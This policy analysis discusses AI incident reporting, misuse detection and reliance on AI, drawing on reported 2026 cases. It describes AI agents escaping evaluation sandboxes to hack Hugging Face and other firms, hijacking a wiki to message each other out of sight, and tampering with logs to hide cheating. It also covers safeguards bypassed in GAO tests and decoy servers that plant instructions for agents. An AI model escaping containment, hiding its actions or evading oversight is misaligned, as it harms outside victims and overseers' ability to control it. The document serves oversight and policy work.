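Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had informed law enforcement agencies but did not know which model was behind the attack. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its own data. The two companies did not work out until July 20 that OpenAI's models had carried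 out the attack, and OpenAI (2026) announced this a day later.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Its later technical report shows that an internal team saw agents break the rules by accessing the internet around May 26. A security alert on June 27 led responders to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A second alert, on July 5, revealed that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The break-in at Hugging Face began four days later.

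OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes what the company found. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic initially reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

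Anthropic was looking hard for incidents in its own records, but that search missed a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. The company found it in August while gathering records for an independent investigation by METR. It then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

The wiki case was different because outside researchers found it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant website for two months and written roughly 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Reuters established that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before they said anything.

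In the Philadelphia case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police had marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay "unacceptable". CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Meta and Google confirmed the break-ins, but it is less clear how long either had known about them.

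Incidents can also occur during a government's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), UK AISI reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions during the institute's tests.

In the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the delay came before the company noticed. Anthropic took at least six months to discover the January break-in and about three months to discover the earliest of the others. Once it found the others, it contacted the victims within four days and told the public within a week. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. A reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so shortening California's 15-day deadline to New York's three days would have saved very little time. Requiring developers to monitor their tests as they ran would have saved months. A shorter deadline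 might have helped with the wiki, because OpenAI's leaders already knew about it.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

California's law probably does not cover the incident. The incident caused no injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so only the law's category about deception could apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think this is less clear. The exclusion may not apply because OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability on a set task, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company.

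But the other conditions are hard to meet. The models may have used every available means to solve their task, which is not clearly deception. Showing that an incident with limited financial damage materially increased the risk of catastrophe is even harder. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot answer such questions before an investigation, which the report is meant to start.

OpenAI's technical report, which came out later, supports them. The company found that models in its hacking evaluations had sometimes tampered with their outputs or logs to hide their cheating. That makes it easier to argue that the models were deceptive, but discovering the tampering took a long internal review.

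If the California duty did apply, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. The deadline was August 4 if the count began on July 20, when OpenAI learned of its role. If an official instead counted from July 5, when OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service, the deadline would be July 20.

New York's law was not in force. If it had been, the same definition would have raised the same doubts, and any report would have been due by July 23 at the new office in the Department of Financial Services.

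The case for a duty to report is strongest in Europe. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the incident was reportable and notes that OpenAI told the AI Office about it. OpenAI has signed the full code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach. Counted from July 20, that deadline was July 25.

The Act's reporting duty begins when a developer puts a model on the market, and the Act exempts research and testing before release. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage, but the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on July 9, two days before the break-in. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument that it didn't owe Europe a report.

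The Commission has not settled the matter. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information, including whether the break-ins had affected any organisations in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission may treat the incidents as failures to assess risk properly during internal research, but lawyers dispute that the Act covers such failures (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

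European law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it, as OpenAI's other incidents show. The company filed a report on the German wiki, although nobody has shown that the agents did measurable harm there. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports, citing the Commission, that the company filed none on another incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

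### Should companies report more, and sooner?

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report events that would change officials' understanding of the risks, even if nobody was harmed. Examples are an unexpected behaviour, a new ability in hacking or biology, or a security failure. They also want regulators to be able to demand details, such as how difficult it was for the models to escape, how quickly the company noticed, and whether anything similar had happened before. OpenAI would have had to mention the alerts of June 27 and July 5 in answer to the last question.

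The obvious drawback of incident reporting is that it gives engineers paperwork during an emergency, when they should be shutting the attack down. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where speed matters, a company could send a simple notice first and a full account later. Anthropic's experience supports this. On July 30, the company described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures in how it had trained its models. By September 9, after more experiments, it had concluded that the models had misread evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless. A government that relied only on the first account would have misunderstood the incidents.

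California is reconsidering its AI safety rules. In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). Pho traces the gap in that law to 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill by State Senator Scott Wiener (*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Newsom later signed the narrower SB 53. In September he issued an order that revived parts of the vetoed bill (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

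### Counting incidents from the news

Governments that want to compare incidents across countries need the same information about each one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a common reporting framework in 2025. Its 29 criteria include the kind and severity of harm and what the AI system was doing. The framework is voluntary, but draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) aims to align European reports with it wherever possible. The OECD also distinguishes incidents, in which AI has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could.

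Until officials collect enough reports in this format, anyone who wants figures has to rely mainly on public databases. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, and the OECD's monitor, which uses software to find and classify news stories. The AI Incident Database is useful for looking up what happened in a particular case. For example, its entry on the Hugging Face break-in, *Incident 1604*, includes editors' notes on the dates.

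The databases are much less useful for measuring how common incidents are. Suppose that *N* incidents happen in a year. An incident reaches a media-based database only if somebody notices it, somebody discloses it and a journalist covers it, so the count is roughly:

count = *N* × share noticed × share disclosed × share covered

If companies notice 20% of 1,000 incidents, half of those become public, and journalists cover half of the public ones, a database built from news reports will have 50 entries. If companies start checking their records and notice 40%, it will have 100, even though AI has become no more dangerous.

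In the summer of 2026, a disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search its records, so incidents from January and April became news between July and September. A chart based on publication dates would show a rise in incidents that summer, even though these had happened earlier. Analysts can correct this by using the date of each incident, but the chart would still omit incidents that nobody found.

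Relying on news coverage also makes candid companies look worse than secretive ones. When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. A ranking based on news stories would have listed them as having the most incidents, even if their competitors had more and didn't disclose them. Small, pervasive harms are less likely to appear in the news, as the Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2023.

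Automatic sorting adds another kind of error. One entry in the monitor, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), is about a company reorganisation. The software labelled it because closing a safety team could plausibly make future harm more likely. That may be true, but an official who counted it alongside break-ins would learn little about how often AI systems fail.

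### What aviation learned about near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

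The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can use it to report mistakes and close calls in confidence. NASA runs the system because pilots might not confide in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes warnings. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

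OpenAI's alerts of June 27 and July 5 concerned close calls of this kind. Its agents had escaped some of their restrictions but had not yet broken into Hugging Face. A confidential notice to other laboratories in early July might have led Anthropic to check its own tests weeks sooner. The American state laws do not require such notices. The European code mentions data on near misses, but as part of a report on a serious incident.

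AI companies currently have a reason to keep quiet about close calls. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins and now face possible proceedings in Brussels and a Federal Trade Commission investigation, while a competitor that never checked its records faces neither. Aviation's example suggests that a government should collect reports of near misses through a separate body that cannot punish anyone, and should protect only companies that report promptly. Under this approach, penalties would still be appropriate for serious carelessness, especially when there is a victim. Arnold and Llerena's proposal to let companies combine reports and remove identifying details is compatible with this approach.

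### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell a government about a problem that their company has missed or not disclosed. Some OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet nearly two months before the company linked its models to the attack on Hugging Face. The company's leaders also knew about the German wiki for weeks before the public did.

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal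 reporting channel and keep the person who made the report informed about any investigation. The state legislature presented these rules as strengthening existing protections.

The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is the word "catastrophic", which means the same as in the reporting rules. To be protected, an engineer who saw the June 27 alert and thought her managers were wrong to let the test continue would have had to connect a misbehaving program on an internal network to a danger of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California's general whistleblower law might protect her if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking another law, but she could not easily have known that before the agents attacked anyone. SB 53 may also not cover contractors, who do much of the testing.

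The EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's general whistleblower protections, which also cover contractors and former employees, have applied to breaches of the AI Act. But if an American company runs a test in San Francisco, its engineers in France may not know about it, and those in San Francisco may doubt that European law would protect them from being fired.

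Whistleblowers work best as a check on companies that already know about an incident, and can do little about incidents that nobody inside the company has noticed, such as the January break-in at Anthropic.

### What reporting will miss

Victims often cannot tell that AI played a part. Hugging Face had unusual expertise and a log of more than 17,000 events, but it still could not identify the model involved. If somebody used a stolen password to copy a clinic's patient records, the clinic might find out which password it was, but the login record would look the same whether a person or an AI agent typed it. The clinic would report a data breach under privacy law, and no AI authority would hear about it.

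The developer of a hosted model can at least search its records afterwards, as Anthropic did, but when someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, only the user has any records. Hugging Face analysed the attack by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, partly so that no stolen credentials would leave the company. A criminal could use the model just as privately, and Z.ai, which made GLM-5.2, would have nothing to report in either case, however strict the law. Officials have to look for such attacks in other ways, such as through threat intelligence and reports from victims of cybercrime.

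Incidents with no outside victim are also easy to hide. The national security think tank CNAS (2026) cites a warning from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, that companies feel less pressure to disclose incidents inside their own systems than incidents that harm other people. If OpenAI's agents had stopped at the company's internal network, the public might never have known. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes the case as the first publicly disclosed and verified one in which AI models compromised an uninvolved organisation by themselves. Anthropic later found a break-in from January, so the case was not the first to happen.

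Reports are useful only if the officials who receive them can understand them. California's Office of Emergency Services has long experience with disasters but little with AI, and New York has to staff its office from scratch. Arnold and Llerena doubt that states have the resources or expertise to handle national security matters. They also criticise state laws that restrict how officials can use companies' assessments of the risks of using their own models internally. In California, according to the legal text published by Counsel Stack, only staff with a specific need to know may see reports on internal use. This restriction protects trade secrets and keeps dangerous details from spreading, but it could also stop a warning from reaching the NSA or the Commerce Department's testing centre, which would be better able to judge it.

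States could solve part of this problem by agreeing in advance which federal specialists may see a report. New York's new office will be able to accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk, though there are no such rules yet. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with authorities in non-EU countries that have signed a suitable agreement. Under such an agreement, a report that OpenAI sent to Brussels could reach the American officials responsible for protecting other online services like Hugging Face, even if no American law required it.

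## How can a government detect misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states?

In the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026, no user intended harm, and the companies could search their own records afterwards. Criminals, terrorists and foreign spies, however, try to hide what they are doing. AI developers, police, intelligence agencies, security companies and victims each see only part of the crime, so a government has to combine their evidence to detect misuse.

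### Who sees what

An AI developer may be the first to see a plot, because the plotter types it into the developer's product. Typically, software flags suspicious conversations, and the developer's investigators read them, look for other accounts run by the same people and ban the whole group. Some developers publish reports on these cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, propaganda and the surveillance of dissidents. In one case, users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop missiles with Claude. The Associated Press's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026) reports that they carried out a failed test of a guided rocket but never fielded a working device. In another case, according to Basu's *Anthropic report* (2026), an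 Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target US naval forces.

Police and intelligence agencies can seize a suspect's phone, intercept messages and recruit informants, so they have a better chance of connecting an account to a person. But they often learn only after a crime that the criminal used AI. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* cites Finnish court records about a 16-year-old who spent nearly four months using ChatGPT to research a stabbing before injuring three classmates in May 2025.

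Security companies that investigate break-ins sometimes find traces of AI in the attackers' files. Fortune (2026) cites data from one of them, Gambit Security, on Russian-speaking criminals who used the AI coding assistant Cursor to hack a Belgian chemical company and six other firms. Some of this evidence exists only because an attacker was careless. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) mentions an attack on South Korean banks. Researchers found histories of the hacker's sessions with Claude in folders the hacker had left open to the internet.

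Victims can report their losses, for example to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They often cannot tell whether AI was involved, so their reports measure the harm much better than they measure AI's role in it.

Nobody has reliable totals for terrorists' use of AI either. In March 2026, Republican congressman Pfluger (2026) asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to study how terrorists use AI. He acknowledged in his letter, quoted by Capitol Releases, that the challenges of countering such threats "are not well understood". In November 2025, the House had passed his bill, which would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess the threat every year.

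### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of October 2026

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. Both groups had connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

The Russian operators used ChatGPT for office work, including writing reports to a superior about a research body in Latin America called the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they also discussed wages, hiring and firing. OpenAI concluded from this that they probably ran the centre. Its local employees apparently believed they were doing honest research.

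OpenAI could then connect the chats to fakes already circulating. In March the fact-checking organisation Lupa Media had reported on a video claiming that Ecuador's government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May Bolivia's government had to deny a claim, made in a forged recording, that it was about to shut off the water supply to La Paz. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) notes that nobody had previously attributed these campaigns to Russia. The chats helped identify who was behind fakes that fact-checkers could show were false.

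The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They also generated social media comments, which attracted little attention. OpenAI rated the reach of the Russian operation 5 on a scale of 1 to 6, the first 5 it had given any operation. It rated the Iranian articles 4 and the comments 2.

OpenAI could see only part of each campaign. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that people, not AI, produced much of the Social Research Center's published material. OpenAI found signs of a connection to Politology, a successor to the influence operations of the Wagner mercenary group, but could not name the agency or person in charge. It suspected that the Iranian accounts belonged to a commercial firm but could not identify which one. The chats were also unreliable evidence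 of success, because the Russian operators told their superior that they had caused events unrelated to their work.

The Bolivian recording came out about five months before OpenAI's report, and the earliest Iranian article appeared in July 2025. OpenAI says it shared information with the relevant authorities. The date of that private warning matters more to a government than the report's publication date, because officials in La Paz could have used the warning to answer the rumour faster.

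### How far to trust a threat report

In August 2026 OpenAI reported on another Russian operation, which it had discovered by investigating AI-generated social media posts. The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) states that the company could not determine how the Russian operators were connected to a handful of people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

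CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings. The institute's statement did not address UNICEF's denial of a partnership, which the institute still claims on its website. Anyone can check the copied articles, but not the evidence that the accounts were Russian, which only OpenAI can check. A government could ask to see that evidence and compare it with its own intelligence.

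Threat reports also give a poor idea of how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but that number depends on how many investigators it employs and where they look. OpenAI also has an interest in some of its findings. In one report, it described Chinese accounts that attacked the company and American data centres. The report may still be accurate, but officials have good reason to want a second source.

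The most useful reports compare what attackers did with AI to what they could have done without it. Anthropic calls this difference uplift and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an attack. It argues that much of the danger comes from AI helping attackers at every stage, and less from AI writing exploits in large numbers. But an AI company sees only what attackers did with its model, so it has to estimate what they could have done without AI.

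### The GAO's tests of four chatbots

Officials can test whether a public AI product would help an attacker before a real attacker tries to use it. In spring 2026 the GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most popular AI platforms according to usage statistics. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators ran the test once on each platform. They checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

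All four platforms produced plans that the GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. Their safeguards reacted every time, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. The report, which became public on November 18, does not identify which platform produced which plan. The four companies told the GAO that they test their systems continually and have improved their safeguards since the spring, so the current versions might be harder to misuse.

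One test per platform is too few to compare the platforms or estimate how often such an attempt would succeed. Even if we pool the four tests, four successes in four attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 100% for the success rate. The investigators were professionals, and a less experienced person might give up after the first refusal or miss a mistake in the plan.

The GAO found that the information was not new, but that the chatbots could combine it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. To measure that advantage, it would have needed a second group of investigators with the same task and deadline but only an ordinary search engine. The uplift would then be:

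uplift = share who succeed with a chatbot − share who succeed with web search alone

The GAO's result is good evidence that the safeguards could fail, but weak evidence about how much the chatbots increased the danger, because it doesn't show how many people could have produced a feasible plan with a search engine. For example, if nine in ten people could do it with a chatbot, the chatbot would add little if eight in ten could do it with a search engine, and a great deal if only one in ten could.

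A plan is also only part of an attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. A well-protected substation, for example, is hard to damage even with a good plan.

Researchers outside government tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025, posing as users planning violence. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave practical help in roughly 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Results varied widely between products. Claude discouraged violence 76% of the time, while Perplexity helped every time. A government that tests only the four most popular products could therefore miss the least safe ones.

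The GAO's method would be more useful for monitoring if officials repeated it every few months with the same scenarios and more attempts. They could also record whether a company noticed the test and told the police. A real plotter whose account is suspended may open another, so a suspension protects people much better if somebody follows it up.

### Checks on DNA orders

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon with help from AI still needs physical materials, and a government can monitor the companies that sell them. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from manufacturers. A manufacturer that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, its staff check who the customer is and why they need the DNA, and can refuse the order or contact the authorities. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, including one running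 on a private computer.

In the United States, screening has depended mainly on guidance and conditions attached to research money. The health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023. In 2024 the Biden administration published a framework under which federally funded scientists would have to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 repeated the funding condition and called for manufacturers to share information about suspicious customers.

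As of early 2026, no federal law required every American manufacturer of synthetic DNA to screen its orders. Export controls and the rules on dangerous pathogens covered some sequences but did not require companies to check every domestic customer. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that year that would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed mandatory checks in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology law.

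Voluntary screening of DNA orders leaves gaps. In an exercise coordinated with the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Customers can also choose a supplier that does not screen, and laboratories can buy machines to make short pieces of DNA themselves.

AI may make screening less reliable. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft used AI to design altered versions of dangerous proteins and found that screening software missed many of them. After the software's developers updated it, it caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team worked only on computers and did not make the proteins. The experiment suggests that screening can keep up with AI-designed proteins if somebody keeps testing the software and every supplier installs the updates.

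### Models that run out of sight

Developers cannot monitor an open-weight model for misuse when it runs on a private computer. Open-weight models lag months behind the best closed ones, which gives some protection against new abilities but none against those that open models already have.

States and criminals use these models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama to gather and process intelligence. The evidence came from a paper the researchers had published themselves. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software that used Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to generate commands for stealing files. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence.

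The APT28 case was partly visible because the software sent requests to Qwen through a service run by Hugging Face instead of running the model on the victim's computer. Hugging Face could therefore have had records of those requests. Governments can ask companies that host open-weight models to look for misuse, much as the developers of closed models do.

Reports about AI-assisted hacking do not always make clear whether the model involved was open or closed. ABC News reported an FBI finding that an open-source AI tool had automated cyber intrusions. An open-source tool may call a closed model over the internet, in which case the model's developer can still see the requests. Investigators have to find out which model the tool used before they know whom to ask.

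Police can recover local models from seized computers, and intelligence agencies may learn about them from informants or intercepted messages. Governments can also look for AI agents on the systems that attackers target. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, set up decoy servers that hide instructions where an AI agent would probably read and follow them. A quick response suggests that the visitor is an AI agent, whichever model it uses. In their first three months, in late 2024 and early 2025, the servers recorded more than eight million attempted attacks but only eight possible AI agents. Agents were much weaker then, so officials would need current figures. The method also misses people who ask a model for advice and then type the commands themselves.

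### When companies pass conversations to the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*), so the figure could reflect more dangerous users, better detection or a lower threshold for calling the police. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*).

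It is difficult to set the threshold for when AI companies should report users to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account of a person who attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February. It did not tell the police at the time because it saw no credible and imminent threat. A lower threshold might have helped, but the police would also have received many conversations from people who posed no danger.

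Even an accurate filter can flag far more harmless users than dangerous ones. Suppose that 1,000 of 700 million users are planning serious violence, and that a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the others. It would flag 900 dangerous users and about 70,000 harmless ones, so only 1.3% of the flagged users would be dangerous. The harmless ones might include crime novelists, worried parents and people who were briefly angry. Trained staff therefore have to review the flags before anyone calls the police, so employees read private conversations.

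American law gives companies some freedom to report what they find. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 lets a communications provider give the government the content of messages if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. Police generally need a warrant to demand content. The law long predates modern AI chatbots, and lawyers disagree about how well it fits them. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly about suspected crimes that threaten somebody's life, but it is unclear whether every chatbot counts as a hosting service.

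Civil-liberties groups object that people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, and may stop if they think the police are reading. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from unreasonable searches, restricts the government but not private companies. A company's referral could therefore give police information they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has urged AI companies to insist on warrants, notify users when the law allows, and fight bulk demands, such as a demand for the names of everyone who typed a particular question.

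The best reply to these objections is that a company that finds a specific plan to kill somebody should not have to wait for a warrant before reporting it. This justifies emergency referrals, but not handing over conversations in general. A reasonable rule would limit referrals to serious and specific threats, require a person to review each one, and leave everything else to warrants. Companies could also publish totals of flagged accounts, referrals and false alarms, which would help officials follow trends without reading anyone's chats.

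A government might weaken its own prosecutions by ordering companies to search every conversation. American courts can treat a company as an agent of the government if it searches on the government's orders, and the Fourth Amendment then applies to the search. Federal law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look for it. Congress could create a similar reporting duty for plans to commit mass violence.

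Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, and they give police a starting point for an investigation. OpenAI already requires some customers to verify their identity before they can use its most capable cybersecurity tools. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, but the Biden administration left office without finalising the rule.

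Identity checks are likely to work better against amateurs than against spies, who can use stolen documents or pay somebody else to open an account. The checks also create records that could endanger dissidents and journalists if a hostile government obtained them. It seems sensible to require identification for tools that can attack a network, but not for asking a chatbot ordinary questions.

### What did AI contribute to the Binance theft?

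In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. According to Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation, the hackers prepared for months, including through sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

The $6.3 billion may not all belong in a total for crimes committed with AI. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. North Korean hackers were stealing cryptocurrency on a large scale well before AI agents were common. Although a fake job interview can work without AI, the hackers might still have used AI to write messages or alter a face on a video call without the victims noticing.

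Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many cases of a disease are due to smoking. If *p*₁ is the chance that the theft would succeed with AI and *p*₀ the chance without it, the share of the expected loss due to AI is:

share due to AI = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

If the hackers had a 60% chance of succeeding with the AI tool and a 50% chance without it, AI would account for a sixth of the loss, or about $1 billion. If their chance without it was only 10%, the share would be five sixths, or more than $5 billion. Nobody can calculate either probability from the Binance theft because there was only one, whereas epidemiologists can compare thousands of smokers with thousands of non-smokers.

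Police could still record in each crime report whether the attacker used AI, whether the attacker took over the victim's AI, at which step this happened, and how confident the investigators are. Over many cases, these records would show which defences need work. If Segal is right about Binance, better monitoring of chatbot accounts would not have prevented the theft, but tighter limits on what the company's own AI tool could do might have.

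## How can a government track reliance on AI in critical infrastructure and finance?

The hackers who robbed Binance in October 2026 took over an AI tool that the company had chosen to use. Any business that depends on AI takes on a similar weakness, and if thousands of businesses depend on the same AI, they all share it. Officials learn little about this dependence from model tests and incident reports, so they also need to know who relies on which system, for what work, and how easily those users could manage without it.

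### Why shared dependence is dangerous

Suppose that 20 hospitals in a region use AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and that each supplier of this software has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. Each hospital will lose its software about once every three years, whether or not the hospitals share a supplier. But the chance that all 20 lose it on the same day is one in 1,000 if they share a supplier, and one in 1,000²⁰, or practically zero, if they have separate suppliers that fail independently. Ambulances can take patients to another hospital when one loses its software, but that doesn't help if all 20 have lost it.

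Hospitals may not know that they share a supplier. An AI product usually runs on a model from one company, which may run on the computers of another. Stein and colleagues give the example of Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral that Microsoft hosts on its Azure servers. If two hospitals bought products built on different developers' models, and Azure hosted both models, an Azure failure could stop both products.

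Organisations that share a model can also make the same mistakes even when it is working normally. If many banks use one model to judge borrowers and it underestimates a certain risk, they will all make the same kinds of bad loans.

A security flaw in shared software is similar, except that someone has to repair it everywhere the software is used. In 2021 hackers began exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into many commercial products. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the government and industry took months to find and fix the affected software, partly because few companies document which open-source code their products contain.

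### What a government could collect

Stein and colleagues want governments to link data on AI's integration into products, its use, and incidents involving it. For each kind of data, they listed specific figures that officials could start requesting. Governments and companies now collect some of these figures, though rarely in the proposed form.

| Information | What officials could learn | Who collects it now |
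|---|---|---|
| Use by industry | Whether a critical sector leans heavily on AI | The US Census Bureau, through a business survey |
| Use by region | Where adoption is fastest | Some AI companies, from their own customers |
| Minutes of downtime at model hosts | How often dependent services might stop | Hosts, many of which list outages on public status pages |
| Purpose of each request | Which uses need attention first | Some developers, which publish selected results |
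| Access to tools such as web browsers | How independently AI systems can act | UK AISI, in its study of 177,000 tools for AI agents |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | How much misuse there is and whether safeguards work | Developers, which publish some cases |
| Incidents | Which failures might recur | The EU's AI Office and California, for serious cases |

For security, the most useful of these figures would probably be AI use by industry, measured by the amount of work a model does. Companies that host models already count this to bill their customers. If they attached a standard industry code to each customer and sent the government the totals for each industry, officials could see, without reading anybody's chats, whether 70% of the electricity industry's AI use went through one company, for example.

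Hosts may not want to hand over these totals, which could show competitors where to find customers. Stein and colleagues note that voluntary reporting could bias the figures, because companies on good terms with the government may provide the most data. They point to Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to answer its surveys. The office also receives anonymised payment data from payment companies, so there is a precedent for regular reports that contain no personal details.

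### What adoption surveys show

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a national sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Between 17% and 20% were using it from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed cites a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that gives a figure of just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

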